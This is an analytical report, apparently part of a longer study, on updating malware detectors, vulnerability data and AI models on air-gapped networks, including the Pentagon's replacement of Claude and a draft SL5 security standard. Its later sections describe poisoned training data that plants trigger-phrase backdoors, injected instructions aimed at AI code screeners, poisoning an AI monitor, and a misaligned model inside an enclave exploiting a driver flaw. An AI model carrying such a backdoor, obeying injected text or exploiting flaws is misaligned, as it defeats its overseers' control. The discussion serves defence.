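Detection models can also misclassify unfamiliar legitimate software as malicious. When Canale trained MalConv without one whole group of legitimate programs, all built with the same Microsoft tools, the model rated 18% of them as almost certainly malicious. A classifier based on structural features performed well. This matters on isolated networks because they often run specialised software that no antivirus vendor has seen.

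### Whether a few updates a year are enough

Several vendors promise air-gapped sites that their learned detectors rarely need updating. Dell (2017) said its models needed updates only "a few times a year", while signature products needed them continually. One of its engineers told eWEEK that the model judges a file by its attributes and that updates for air-gapped machines would arrive on signed physical media such as a USB drive. Cylance, which worked with Dell on the product, said that traditional products often need several signature updates in one day, according to Route Fifty (2017). Deep Instinct promises over 99% efficacy against unknown threats with one or two updates a year.

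Independent tests give some support to quarterly updates. Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025), in *EMBER2024*, trained a classifier on 52 weeks of files and tested it on the next 12 weeks. It caught 94.48% of the malware while wrongly flagging 1% of legitimate files. *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (2026) reports that a detector based on language models showed no significant decline over nine months. However, all of that malware came from the period covered by the language models' training, so the result is little evidence of how the detector would perform on later malware. The same detector caught only 55% of the malware in a different collection.

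Evidence for longer intervals is weaker. In *Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions* (2024), the oldest Windows models often detected up to 15 percentage points less malware than the newest. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (Minnei, Manca and colleagues, 2026) compared classifiers that were never retrained with ones retrained regularly on fully labelled data. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the classifiers that were never retrained detected an average of 56.6% of Windows malware, compared with 86.7% for the retrained ones. On Android, the averages were 74.9% and 82.2%. The Windows gap is probably larger than it would be for a commercial product, because the model that was never retrained had trained on only one month of files and the data came from two differently sampled collections.

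A few updates a year therefore seem adequate for common malware, but one a year looks risky. The case for infrequent updates is weakest for the attackers most likely to target an isolated network. Joyce and colleagues gathered 6,315 malicious files that no scanner on VirusTotal had detected at first. Their classifier scored 0.997 on ordinary malware but only 0.57 on these files, on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards catching malware without false alarms. It scored 0.90 on malware families absent from its training data. Some of the drop to 0.57 occurred because malicious files made up a much smaller share of that test, but the classifier clearly struggled with evasive malware.

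Infrequent updates also help those attackers directly. Anyone who obtains a copy of the detector can test malware against it and use the results until the target site installs a new version.

Other learned detectors age faster. *MANTIS* (2025), which describes a classifier for malicious internet domains, recommends retraining at least every two weeks because precision falls noticeably after 14 days. An isolated network has little use for that classifier, but the example shows that machine learning alone does not keep a detector accurate for months.

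### What products lose without their cloud service

Many security products query the vendor's servers when they find an unfamiliar file. AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026) measured how much detection drops when they can't. In March, it scanned 10,000 malicious files with 20 consumer products, with and without an internet connection.

| Product | Detected offline | Detected online |
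|---|---|---|
| ESET | 96.4% | 96.7% |
| Microsoft | 89.2% | 98.1% |
| McAfee | 86.1% | 99.2% |
| Quick Heal | 70.4% | 88.3% |
| Panda | 56.1% | 88.2% |
| Average of all 20 | 91.2% | 96.8% |

On average, the products missed nearly three times as many files offline as online. Five products, including Bitdefender, detected the same share in both cases. All 20 had their latest updates, so these figures reflect only the loss of the cloud service. An isolated site with old signatures would do worse. Products made for businesses may behave differently. The scans also exclude protection that acts when a malicious file runs, because the laboratory tested that only online.

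False alarms can also rise offline because the product cannot check files against the vendor's online list of safe programs. AV-Comparatives adds that keeping some detection in the cloud makes it harder for malware authors to adapt to new rules, an advantage that a fully offline product lacks.

Some vendors now run more of their detection on the customer's own equipment. Palo Alto Networks' *Local Deep Learning for Advanced Threat Prevention* describes a module that analyses suspicious traffic without querying the cloud. The module still gets its latest models through content updates, so an isolated site has to import those.

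### Retraining a classifier inside the boundary

A malware classifier is small enough to replace often. MalConv has about 1.07 million weights, or 4.3 megabytes at four bytes each. A site could also import training data and build the classifier itself. Joyce and colleagues described each file with 2,568 numbers and collected 50,500 files a week. At four bytes per number, a week's data take up about 520 megabytes, which the $70 diode could carry in about ten seconds. Ponte and colleagues trained their best detector in four minutes on a powerful desktop computer after extracting the features.

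This method has two advantages over importing a finished model. The numbers have a fixed format that a guard can check, and the malware never has to enter the network. The site can also add its own legitimate software to the training data, which should reduce false alarms. But a format check cannot detect files that an attacker has mislabelled.

Correct labels have to come from outside. Minnei and colleagues tried retraining classifiers on their own labels for new files. On Windows, detection was between 47% and 53%, compared with 56.6% without retraining, because the classifier reinforced its own mistakes. With expert labels for 10% of the new files, detection reached about 85%. Even outside experts need time, and Joyce and colleagues waited at least 90 days before settling each file's label.

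The low-side team can run a copy of the isolated network's classifier on fresh malware to decide when a new model is worth sending. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) supports this approach. In 400 experiments, retraining only after a statistical test detected drift was almost as accurate as retraining on a fixed schedule.

### Flaws disclosed after a language model's training

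A language model's weights contain nothing about flaws disclosed after the cutoff date of its training data. *AutoPatch* (2025) reports that a November 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023, wrote code with a memory error that the public flaw catalogue lists under 2025.

A site can supply many of the missing facts without replacing the model by using retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a local database and adds the relevant records to the model's prompt. The public catalogue holds more than 300,000 flaws. If each record takes up 2 kilobytes, 1,000 new ones take up 2 megabytes, a hundred-thousandth of the size of a 200-gigabyte model. A site with a diode could import new records every day.

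The model's answers then depend on finding the right record. *LLM Embedding-based Attribution (LEA)* (2025) describes an experiment with 50 flaws from each year and models whose training ended by mid-2024. The models received the correct official description of a flaw, general information about flaws, or a wrong description. The researchers expected the models to rely more on the supplied text for flaws from 2025. If so, a wrong record would do the most harm for new flaws, because the model has no earlier information to contradict it.

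When the record of an old flaw changes, the outdated version in a model's training data can conflict with the updated one in the database, according to *Tug-of-War within A Decade* (2026). Simple searches also often confuse flaws that have similar identifiers and descriptions. Part of the study's remedy is extra training that makes the model rely on the updated record. A site might need that training only once per model, because what the model learns should also apply to later records.

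Staff should also check how their model responds when the database has no answer. *Using LLMs for Security Advisory Investigations* (2025) tested whether ChatGPT, without a database, could tell 100 real flaw identifiers from 100 invented ones. An isolated site can easily repeat this test. If its model describes flaws that don't exist, the surrounding software should withhold answers unless the search has found a matching record.

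A small daily import can therefore replace a new model for questions about a particular flaw, product or version. It helps less when the model writes or reviews code, because the search program has to match the code to a known flaw before it can supply the record. A database also does little for a model that is too weak to follow complicated code.

### Finding and repairing flaws on site

AI that finds flaws and writes fixes inside the boundary could reduce the need for imports much further. The Pentagon's inspector general has described a test in which one model found more than 10,000 serious flaws. A site that ran such a model on its own programs would not have to wait for a vulnerability feed to list a flaw or for a courier to bring the patch.

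The case for searching for flaws on site is strongest for software that the organisation wrote itself. Its developers have the source code, the tests and the authority to change it. Public feeds don't cover secret programs, so an on-site search may be the only way to find their flaws.

Commercial software is harder to repair because it usually arrives without source code. An AI system can examine the compiled program, but changing it breaks the vendor's signature, and the site may lose the vendor's support. The next official update may overwrite the repair or conflict with it. If data isn't allowed to leave the network, the vendor may never learn of the flaw, which would leave its other customers exposed.

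Someone also has to test each fix. The team in the earlier example could process 60 patches a month and received 50. If an AI system on site found ten more flaws a month and wrote a fix for each, the backlog would grow without limit. Automated tests could raise the team's capacity, but only at sites with a realistic test system.

Computing power is another limit, because the site has to own the hardware. Suppose a network runs 50 million lines of code, each line averages ten tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), and the site's server can process 2,000 tokens a second. Reading all the code once would take about three days. An agent that had to read it 30 times to trace how its parts interact would need almost three months, and by then some of the programs would have changed.

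A smaller model needs less hardware but may make worse decisions. A model with 4 billion weights would take up about 8 gigabytes. When Canale tested one on sorting alerts, it wrongly dismissed 36% of alerts about real attacks of unfamiliar types. After further training meant to improve the model, that figure rose to between 43% and 86%.

For commercial products, an on-site model may be more useful for temporary protection than for permanent repairs. It could suggest closing a network port or draft a detection rule from an imported report, and staff could reverse either change if it caused trouble. The site would still need to import the vendor's patch, but it would be less exposed while it waited.

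## Replacing and updating language models on classified networks

A searchable database can supply a language model with new facts, but installing a more capable model means importing new weights and often new software to run them. In 2024 Microsoft opened a GPT-4 service for US intelligence agencies on a cloud with no internet connection, about 14 months after OpenAI released the model to the public. Late that year Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, became the first AI company to clear the Pentagon's security checks for classified use, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*.

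In February 2026 the US government ordered the military to stop using Claude. The date of the order is public and officials later reported their progress in switching to other models, which gives a rare measurement of how long it takes to replace a model on classified systems.

### The 30-day target

In a strategy memo of 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that his department could not work with models that were months or years old (Department of War, 2026). He told its Chief Digital and AI Office to make it possible to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release. This was to be a primary criterion for buying models. The law firm Holland & Knight suggests in a guide for contractors, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, that contract awards may come to depend more on how often a company updates its products.

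Hegseth expected security authorisation, testing, certification and contracting to be among the obstacles, and ordered a board to meet monthly with the power to waive any requirement not set by law. He also accepted more risk from the models, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

Some faults in a model appear only in use, so installing a new model quickly carries a risk, as installing a patch quickly does. If faults in new models were found at the same rate as those in the security patches that Beattie and colleagues studied, with a time constant of about 25 days, 30% of the expected harm would remain after 30 days.

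The memo does not define deployment. The department could count the model as deployed when the first user of an unclassified portal gets it or when the last user on a top-secret network does, and those dates may be months apart.

### From order to completion

President Trump announced the ban on 27 February, after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. xAI, the maker of Grok, was already available as an alternative, having become the second company approved for classified use that week, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon formally notified Anthropic on 5 March that it considered the company a supply-chain risk, Fortune (2026) reported. A district judge ruled against the Pentagon over the designation in August, but an appeals court upheld the blacklisting in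 a separate case on 25 September, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

The military was using Claude in Maven Smart System, a Palantir operations platform, during classified operations against Iran. In mid-February, an official had conceded that Claude would be hard to replace quickly because rival models were "just behind" in specialised government uses, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026).

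The Pentagon gave itself six months to replace Anthropic's products. It started testing replacements at the beginning of March, according to The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said on 17 March that it would take more than a month even to start moving away from the Anthropic products in use against Iran.

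In May the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX (by then the owner of xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The Department of War's *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies to Deploy Capabilities* covers networks at IL6, the level for secret data, and IL7, the level for highly restricted data, but gives no date for the models' arrival on them. Military users had meanwhile been slow to give up Claude, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*.

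In June Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their buying procedures so that they can quickly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors, and to submit standard methods for testing AI. It also requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable a system the military depends on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. A new version of a model is presumably a material change, so each update needs approval, and the 30-day target leaves little time to get it.

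On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said Maven had moved months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). By 14 October Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, had told CBS that the Pentagon no longer used Anthropic's models (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*).

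The whole change took between 195 and 229 days, roughly seven months, which was longer than the six-month limit. Michael did not explain whether his 90% referred to systems, users or the amount of work. He and Sankar both had reason to describe the change as smooth, since Michael was responsible for it and Sankar's company runs the main platform. Installing a new version of an existing supplier's model should take less time, because the contract and many of the connections are already in place.

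### Where the time went

| Possible cause | Public evidence | Known duration |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | OpenAI signed within hours of the ban, and the eight-company agreements followed in May | Hours to about two months |
| Approval | Accounts of strict security reviews | None published for classified systems |
| Retesting | Trials with 25 heavy users of AI | At least 12 weeks |
| Integration | Staff had to disconnect Claude from each system separately | Maven finished months before the rest |
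| File transfer | None | Hours, by the calculation below |
| Users' habits | Reports that users were slow to switch | None published |

These activities overlapped, so their durations cannot be added. If Stanley's estimate was right, at least 48 days passed before the transition began in the operations against Iran. That is between a fifth and a quarter of the whole period.

Contracts were probably not the main cause of delay, at least for the first replacement. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping models and installing new ones is simple. The work around the model takes longer. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, said that even installing Microsoft Office there takes months. She also expects mistakes after a switch, because operators who have learned to check for Claude's typical errors may miss the different errors its replacement makes.

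The trials show why retesting is hard to avoid. The 25 users, from five regional commands, tried models from OpenAI and Google on a platform separate from Maven. The models responded differently to the same prompts, and users got better results when they varied the prompts by model. A unit that has spent a year refining its instructions for Claude may therefore have to rewrite them for a new model. The Pentagon has not published scores or rankings from the trials.

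The Pentagon's unclassified side provides a better-dated example of approval. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced on 9 February that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil, the department's AI portal. In June an OpenAI manager expected a launch in early July, according to Nextgov's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’* (2026). ChatGPT launched there on 31 August, 203 days after the announcement. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) quotes a former official who called the preparation "arduous". Staff have to find computing power, set up users and their permissions, and compile the data the model will use. DISA builds the environment, while the NSA looks for ways attackers could get in or the model could get out.

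Crossing into a classified network may account for little of the delay in the Anthropic case. ChatGPT took a similar time, nearly seven months, to reach an unclassified portal, which required no transfer through a guard or by courier.

Michael thinks the Pentagon's mistake was to rely on one model. If a second approved model had already been running on the same platform, staff could have redirected many requests to it immediately. Keeping it ready would have required extra hardware and a second set of tests for every update.

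Neither project involved cyber defence. ChatGPT on GenAI.mil handles planning, policy, logistics and administration, according to the Department of War, and Claude mainly summarised information for its military users. A model that only sorts security alerts might be quicker to replace, because it has fewer users and its answers are easier to score. An agent that can change network settings would probably take longer, because staff would have to test its actions as well as its answers.

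### What a model update contains

The largest part of an update is the file of weights, which are numbers. A guard can check that the file has the expected format and size, but these checks do not show how the model will behave. Some older formats can hide code that runs when a program opens the file, while newer formats hold only the numbers and a description of how they are arranged.

Serving software loads the weights into the memory of specialised chips, divides the work among them and handles requests from many users at once. A model with a new internal design may need a new version of this software and new drivers for the chips. These are ordinary programs, so they present the same inspection problems as other software.

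Safety filters are often separate, smaller models that screen prompts and answers. If they were tuned on the old model's answers, they may block harmless output from the new one or miss harmful output. A vendor can watch for misuse on the internet and adjust its filters within hours, but cleared staff have to do this on a secret network.

The site then has to compare the new model with the old one on its own tasks. Suppose the old model answers 90% of test questions correctly and the new one 85%. With about 350 questions for each model, that difference is twice its standard error and so unlikely to be due to chance. If judging each answer takes five minutes, 25 testers could judge all 700 in less than two and a half hours each. Repeating the test for 20 kinds of task would take each tester about 47 hours. A site could therefore finish well within 30 days if it had already written the questions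 and agreed on the correct answers.

Finally, the site needs to be able to roll back to the old model, which works only if staff have kept its weights, software, filters and prompts together. Rollback is quickest if the old model is still running, but running both versions side by side doubles the number of chips needed. A 200-gigabyte model alone needs at least three chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and a 2-terabyte model needs at least 25. An isolated site cannot temporarily rent the extra chips from outside.

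### Whether bandwidth is the bottleneck

Most vendors do not publish the size of their leading models. A model with a trillion two-byte weights would take up 2 terabytes. The slower link in the table is the $70 diode running pydiode, and the faster one is an assumed link with a usable speed of 10 gigabits per second.

| Size of weights | 426 Mbit/s | 10 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| 200 gigabytes | 1 hour 3 minutes | 2 minutes 40 seconds |
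| 2 terabytes | 10 hours 26 minutes | 27 minutes |

Even the slowest of these transfers takes only about 1.4% of the 30 days. Unpacking, scanning and hashing the files would add some hours.

Reliability is a bigger concern than speed on the cheap link. Even after 10,000 one-gigabit test transfers without a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.03%. A 2-terabyte model would take 16,000 transfers of that size, so as many as five pieces could fail. The sender could guard against this by transmitting the whole model twice, which would take 21 hours.

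A courier can carry 2 terabytes on a single portable drive, but if the courier travels monthly, as in the earlier example, about half of new models would miss the target. The Pentagon could meet the target with the weekly courier or the continuous diode if it could test a model in seven days, the time the example assumes for a patch. But the trials of Claude's replacements lasted at least 12 times as long.

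### The record so far

The Pentagon missed the target with OpenAI's models on its unclassified portal, GenAI.mil. GPT-5.4 came out on 5 March (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4, its most powerful model for enterprise work*), and it was the version available when ChatGPT reached the portal 179 days later. That was a first installation, so GPT-5.6 is a fairer test of how quickly the department can update. DW reported its public release on 9 July, and 53 days later, on 31 August, a source told DefenseScoop (*Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*) that military users would get it "soon".

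Official accounts of the classified networks lack the detail needed for the same calculation. The May announcement does not list model versions, and Michael said in September only that Maven's users had seen "newer versions" of ChatGPT. The department should have the figures, because Hegseth's memo requires monthly internal reports on deployment speed for its main AI projects, including GenAI.mil.

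If a vendor releases a new model every R days and each takes D days to deploy, the number of newer versions that users are missing is, on average,

D / R

Michael expected rival companies to release comparable new models every month or two. If a new model came out every 60 days (R = 60), a department that met the 30-day target would be half a version behind on average, while one that took 179 days would be three versions behind. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 were already out when GPT-5.4 arrived on GenAI.mil.

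Earlier access could help. Under an executive order that Trump signed in June, AI developers can voluntarily share models with the government 30 days before release. This is meant to address cybersecurity risks, but if the Pentagon could also use those 30 days for its own approval tests, it would have 60 days in all. It would still need to work faster than it did with GPT-5.4.

Users may not get the full benefit of a recent model if it isn't connected to other software. One official told Vincent that they got as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. The official said this was because GenAI.mil could not read an inbox or accept requests from other programs. An isolated network can have the same problem if it receives the newest weights without the tools that let a model search files and run code.

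### Vendor-run models and open weights

Agencies can use a vendor's model on a classified cloud, where the vendor or its partners maintain it, or they can themselves run a model with openly published weights. NSPM-11 allows both, and lets agencies develop their own models where commercial ones are unsuitable.

Palantir and NVIDIA began offering US agencies the second option in June 2026. *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a package based on NVIDIA's open Nemotron models. An agency can run the models on air-gapped equipment, train them on its own data and keep the resulting weights. It can then continue improving them with feedback from daily use, without sending anything to an outside company. The companies also intend the package for civilian work, such as food safety and highways.

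An agency that uses an open-weight model already has the files, so it would not lose the model in a dispute like the one with Anthropic. Its staff can also decide exactly when to change the model. But the agency still depends on NVIDIA's chips and on Palantir's software, which manages deployment and access to data. Changing Palantir's software could be as slow as changing the model.

The agency also takes on work that a vendor would otherwise do. When a better open model comes out, the earlier training does not transfer automatically, so staff have to keep their training data, repeat the training on the new weights and test the result again. A model trained on secret data is also secret, so they cannot send a faulty one to its original maker for repair.

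An open model may be quicker to deploy, because the agency needs no agreement with the vendor about each use and can begin testing on the day of release, but it may also be less capable. If the best open model matches what the best closed model could do six months earlier, an agency that installs it in 14 days gets abilities that first became public about 194 days before. An agency that takes 195 days to install the closed model is in almost the same position. The first agency would easily meet the Pentagon's 30-day target and the second would miss it by more than five months, because the target measures only the time since a model's release, not its capability.

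## A proposed air-gapped network for AI development

AI companies may eventually have to isolate the networks on which they develop their models, and would then face many of the same update problems as the military. The US research institute RAND (2024) defined five security levels for AI systems, from SL1, which can withstand only amateur attackers, to SL5, which could withstand most top-priority operations by the most capable states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes what the highest level would require. The assumed attacker has the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure.

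The document is a first draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from leading AI companies and wants SL5 to be achievable by 2028 or 2029. It is meant mainly for a company close to automating its own AI research. The group expects that at that stage a model's value will come increasingly from research inside the company rather than from customers, which makes an air gap more practical. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo wrote in 2025 that no existing facility could both make full use of the leading AI systems and defend them against the attackers SL5 is meant to stop.

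### Two boundaries

The design puts model development, training and internal use on an air-gapped network, which may span several sites connected by encrypted links. That network contains weight enclaves, which are smaller isolated networks that hold the most valuable model weights and every system that needs direct access to them.

The enclaves' main purpose is to stop model weights from leaving. Hardware limits how fast data can flow out, so even an undetected thief would need an impractically long time to steal them. At a hypothetical limit of 1 megabit per second, copying out a 2-terabyte model would take 185 days. The draft sets no such limit on incoming data, so a patch could enter at full speed.

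All data from outside first goes to a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems. Automated tools screen it there, pass what seems safe and quarantine the rest. The draft's summary says that data stays in staging until it has been through both automated detection and human review, but the detailed controls require human review only for quarantined data, and a company may review just a sample of that. Most imports could therefore enter without anyone looking at them.

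Software must pass a second check before it can run in an enclave, which blocks every program that staff have not tested and cryptographically signed. Nobody may write code interactively there. Outside the enclaves, AI models can write and run their own experiments on confined machines with few privileges, even if no human has fully reviewed the code.

### What the draft requires for updates

Thiergart and colleagues wrote the standard as an overlay on NIST's general catalogue of security controls. They quote each control they chose and add guidance for SL5.

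| Type of update | Requirement | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Malware signatures | Update automatically when new releases appear | How automatic updates cross the air gap |
| Threat intelligence | Collect indicators from outside sources and give them to security staff, reviewers and the developers of detection tools | Route and frequency |
| Patches | Assess before updating; test and sign before use in an enclave | Deadline for installation |
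| Firmware for AI chips | Accept only files with the manufacturer's signature | Deadline for installation |
| Vulnerability feeds | None | Whether and how to import them |

The signature rule uses NIST's wording, which suits a connected network. An isolated network could nearly meet the rule by sending signature files through staging on a fixed schedule, but the draft does not describe this.

The larger gap is that the draft includes none of the separate controls in NIST's catalogue for repairing software flaws, scanning for vulnerabilities and receiving security advisories. It quotes a requirement that developers correct the flaws they find in testing, but that does not cover flaws that someone else discovers after installation. Nevo's list of attacks on AI systems, taken from the RAND report, includes attacks on out-of-date software.

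The omission probably reflects the draft's scope. This version covers only what companies must plan years ahead, such as buildings and chips, and later versions will build on the Pentagon's IL6 rules for secret data. Those versions should bring in NIST's control on repairing flaws, which lets each organisation set its own time limit for installing updates. But an import route can also take years to prepare. A new guard takes two to five years to develop, according to the Pentagon briefing on cross-domain solutions. A company that left the import route until last could have a finished air gap and no quick way to patch anything behind it.

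Nevo wants US intelligence agencies to send AI companies regular and emergency reports on threats to their systems, and some of those reports would be classified. Under the draft, a company's own security chief can accredit its site, but the network could not hold classified reports unless the government also approved it.

### One urgent patch

Suppose the maker of a cluster's AI chips discloses a serious flaw in the chips' driver, the program the operating system uses to control them, and releases a fix. The driver runs inside the enclaves. The draft gives no times for any step, so every figure here is illustrative.

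| Stop | If it passes screening | If the tools quarantine it |
|---|---|---|
| Download and check of the maker's signature | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Automated screening in staging | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| Human review | None | 24 hours |
| Transfer into the air-gapped network | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Security assessment and testing | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Approval and signing by the company | 8 hours | 8 hours |
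| Transfer into the enclaves and installation | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Total | 111 hours (4.6 days) | 135 hours (5.6 days) |

CISA's three-day limit for the most dangerous flaws does not bind a private company, but it is a useful comparison. To meet it, staff would have to finish testing in 33 hours, or in 9 hours if the screening tools had quarantined the patch. The tools might do so because a security fix may include test code that triggers the flaw, which they could easily mistake for an attack.

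The company could save time by preparing a test cluster, having reviewers on call and agreeing in advance who can approve an urgent fix. It could also tighten access to the affected machines while it waits. Isolation makes a five-day delay less dangerous than on a connected cluster, but the draft treats the company's own AI models as possible insiders, and a misaligned model running in the enclave could try to exploit the flaw without having to cross the air gap.

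If the new driver crashed, the manufacturer would normally ask for a memory dump. A dump from an enclave might contain model weights, so the company would have to diagnose the fault itself or describe it to the manufacturer in words. The company also could not fix the chip's firmware on its own, even if its AI found the flaw, because the chip would reject any version without the manufacturer's signature.

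### Why an AI site imports so much

A power station can run the same control programs for years. The Siemens controller in the earlier example needed 13 updates in seven years, and its engineers had no reason to try new software in between. AI researchers change their programs constantly, often because someone outside has published a better method.

The NIST draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) describes the layers of software involved. Drivers and toolkits for each make of chip, such as Nvidia's CUDA, form the bottom layer. General libraries for building models, such as PyTorch, sit above them, followed by specialised ones for training very large models. Separate programs divide the work among machines. A new chip or model design can require new versions of several layers at once. Nevo estimates that the largest codebases at leading AI companies have up to billions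 of lines.

Attackers already use this supply chain. Guo and Tomlinson note that in December 2022 attackers targeted PyTorch through a malicious dependency called torchtriton. At SL5, RAND calls for accepting software only from inside the company or from an extremely reliable source. *Implications of the AI security gap*, a 2025 essay by a member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that in-house replacements have far fewer users than popular public tools, so fewer people find their flaws. The company would import fewer backdoors but might write more vulnerabilities of its own. AI tools that find flaws should reduce this disadvantage, as the essay accepts.

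Training data is the bulkiest import. A text collection of 15 trillion tokens, at about four bytes each, takes up 60 terabytes and would cross a 10-gigabit link in about 13 hours. A petabyte of video would take nine days. Those times are tolerable for occasional imports, so the harder problem is deciding whether the data is safe.

### Screening text for hidden attacks

A malware scanner can recognise known malicious code or watch what a file does when it runs, but poisoned training data has no effect until a model learns from it. A few hundred documents may together train a model to behave differently when a particular phrase appears in its input, even if each document is grammatical, accurate and harmless to a human reader. A tool that screens documents one at a time may therefore have nothing to detect.

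Manipulative content affects a model after it has been trained. A web page or code comment may contain instructions that an AI system follows as if they came from its user. The draft warns that attackers can aim such text at the AI tools that screen incoming code.

The methods that guards use do not help much here. Any ordinary text passes a format check, and rebuilding a document preserves the words that carry the attack. A company also cannot simply ban suspicious text, because its safety researchers need to study manipulative prompts.

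Attackers can also compensate for a good detector. Suppose an attack needs 100 poisoned documents to get through and the detector catches 90% of those planted. If each document had an independent 10% chance of getting through, the attacker would have to plant about 1,000. But an attacker who first tested drafts against a similar detector, as malware developers do, might need little more than 100.

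There is too much imported data for people to review. If a company imported a billion documents and its tools flagged 0.1% of them, reviewers would have a million to read. At two minutes each, that would take about 33,000 hours, or a year's work for 17 people. A company can avoid most of this work by discarding flagged documents, since losing 0.1% of a training set usually matters little, but a patch has to be imported whole.

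Thiergart and colleagues call reliable detection an open research problem and concede that the best available defences are insufficient against sophisticated attackers. They require companies to invest in better detectors and to record which version screened each item, so that staff can rescan old data when the detectors improve. A later scan may find a poisoned document, but it does not remove what a model has already learned from it. The company might have to retrain the model from a copy saved before it was trained on the document.

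The design protects better against theft than against sabotage. A hardware limit on outgoing data works even if nobody notices the thief, but protection against poisoned imports depends on noticing them. The Apollo Research essay argues that incoming data is harder to restrict because experiments need so much of it. In one of its examples, an attacker poisons the training data of an AI monitor that checks a more powerful model's work, and could then cause serious harm without stealing anything. According to the essay, attackers will probably be less interested in sabotage than in theft, but sabotage would be much easier at a well-defended company.

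### NIST's draft on AI data centres

Guo and Tomlinson's draft, which NIST published in July 2026 as SP 800-239, covers AI data centres in general. Its basic design connects to the outside world through a gateway for customer requests and transfer machines that fetch datasets. The draft treats isolation as an option, noting that operators sometimes need a physical air gap to keep training data untainted and legally compliant, and that some high-security sites can limit the speed of data in both directions. If a site applied the 1-megabit limit from the earlier example to incoming data, a 5-gigabyte software package would take 11 hours to arrive.

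The draft sets no rule or deadline for patches and does not explain how an air-gapped site would receive them. It does describe the pressure to patch quickly. According to Guo and Tomlinson, the average time between a flaw's disclosure and its first confirmed exploitation has fallen by "more than 1,000" since 2018, but they give no unit.

NIST intends to draw on its security overlay for supercomputers, by Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026), when it writes full guidelines. The overlay adapts 60 controls and builds on NIST's moderate baseline. That baseline includes the control on repairing flaws, so the guidelines may eventually include a patching requirement. The current draft is voluntary for private companies, but the law firm Wiley Rein, in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), expects that the final version may be included in federal contracts.

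Guo and Tomlinson give much more attention to performance. They want detailed logs that do not slow the computing, and a balance between security and speed. They also recommend that operators save a training run's progress regularly and, when a machine fails, repeat only the lost work.

Operators could use the same methods to install patches, although the draft does not suggest it. Suppose each machine is out of service for an hour while staff patch it. Patching 5% of the cluster at a time would take 20 hours and lose as much computing time as stopping the whole cluster for one hour, but the training run could continue throughout. This works only if patched and unpatched machines can share a job. If a new driver is incompatible with the old one, the whole run has to stop, and its managers will be tempted to postpone the patch until the run ends weeks later.

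### Whether isolation would slow research too much

The Apollo Research essay argues that many people in AI underestimate the burden of strict security. Researchers would have to wait for permission to run some experiments, use new tools or unlock a workspace after a false alarm. They could export less data and discuss their work with fewer colleagues. Safety research might suffer most, because much of it consists of testing the most capable model in many ways, which requires wide access. The essay offers no measurements of these effects, but it still argues that strict security is justified for technology that could cause extreme harm.

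A fixed approval delay reduces research output by a larger share as experiments get faster. If an experiment takes three days and approval adds one, a researcher who waits each time completes 25% fewer experiments. If automation cuts the experiment to six hours and approval still takes a day, the researcher completes 80% fewer. Human approvals would therefore slow research most at a company that had automated it, which is the case the group designed SL5 for.

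Competition makes companies reluctant to accept such a cost alone. Nevo warns that a company that invests heavily in security will be at a disadvantage if its rivals don't. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic has similarly argued that some earlier commitments in its safety policy make sense only if other companies match them, because otherwise it might fall behind.

Thiergart (2025), the standard's lead author, accepts part of the complaint. In *Security*, a conference talk, she said that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of secret government programmes would reduce productivity too much, and that US security clearances take too long for the AI industry. She proposed adapting government methods where possible, inventing new ones where necessary and making the systems radically simpler. Simpler systems should also need fewer patches.

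The draft follows this approach by reserving its strictest software rules for the enclaves. In the wider network, AI models can run experiments on confined machines without waiting for a full human review, which avoids much of the 80% loss in the example. Researchers could also still use their company's own models, which run inside the air gap. They would still have to wait for outside packages and datasets. Interpretability researchers, who study a model's internal workings, would have to work under the enclave rules because they need the weights.

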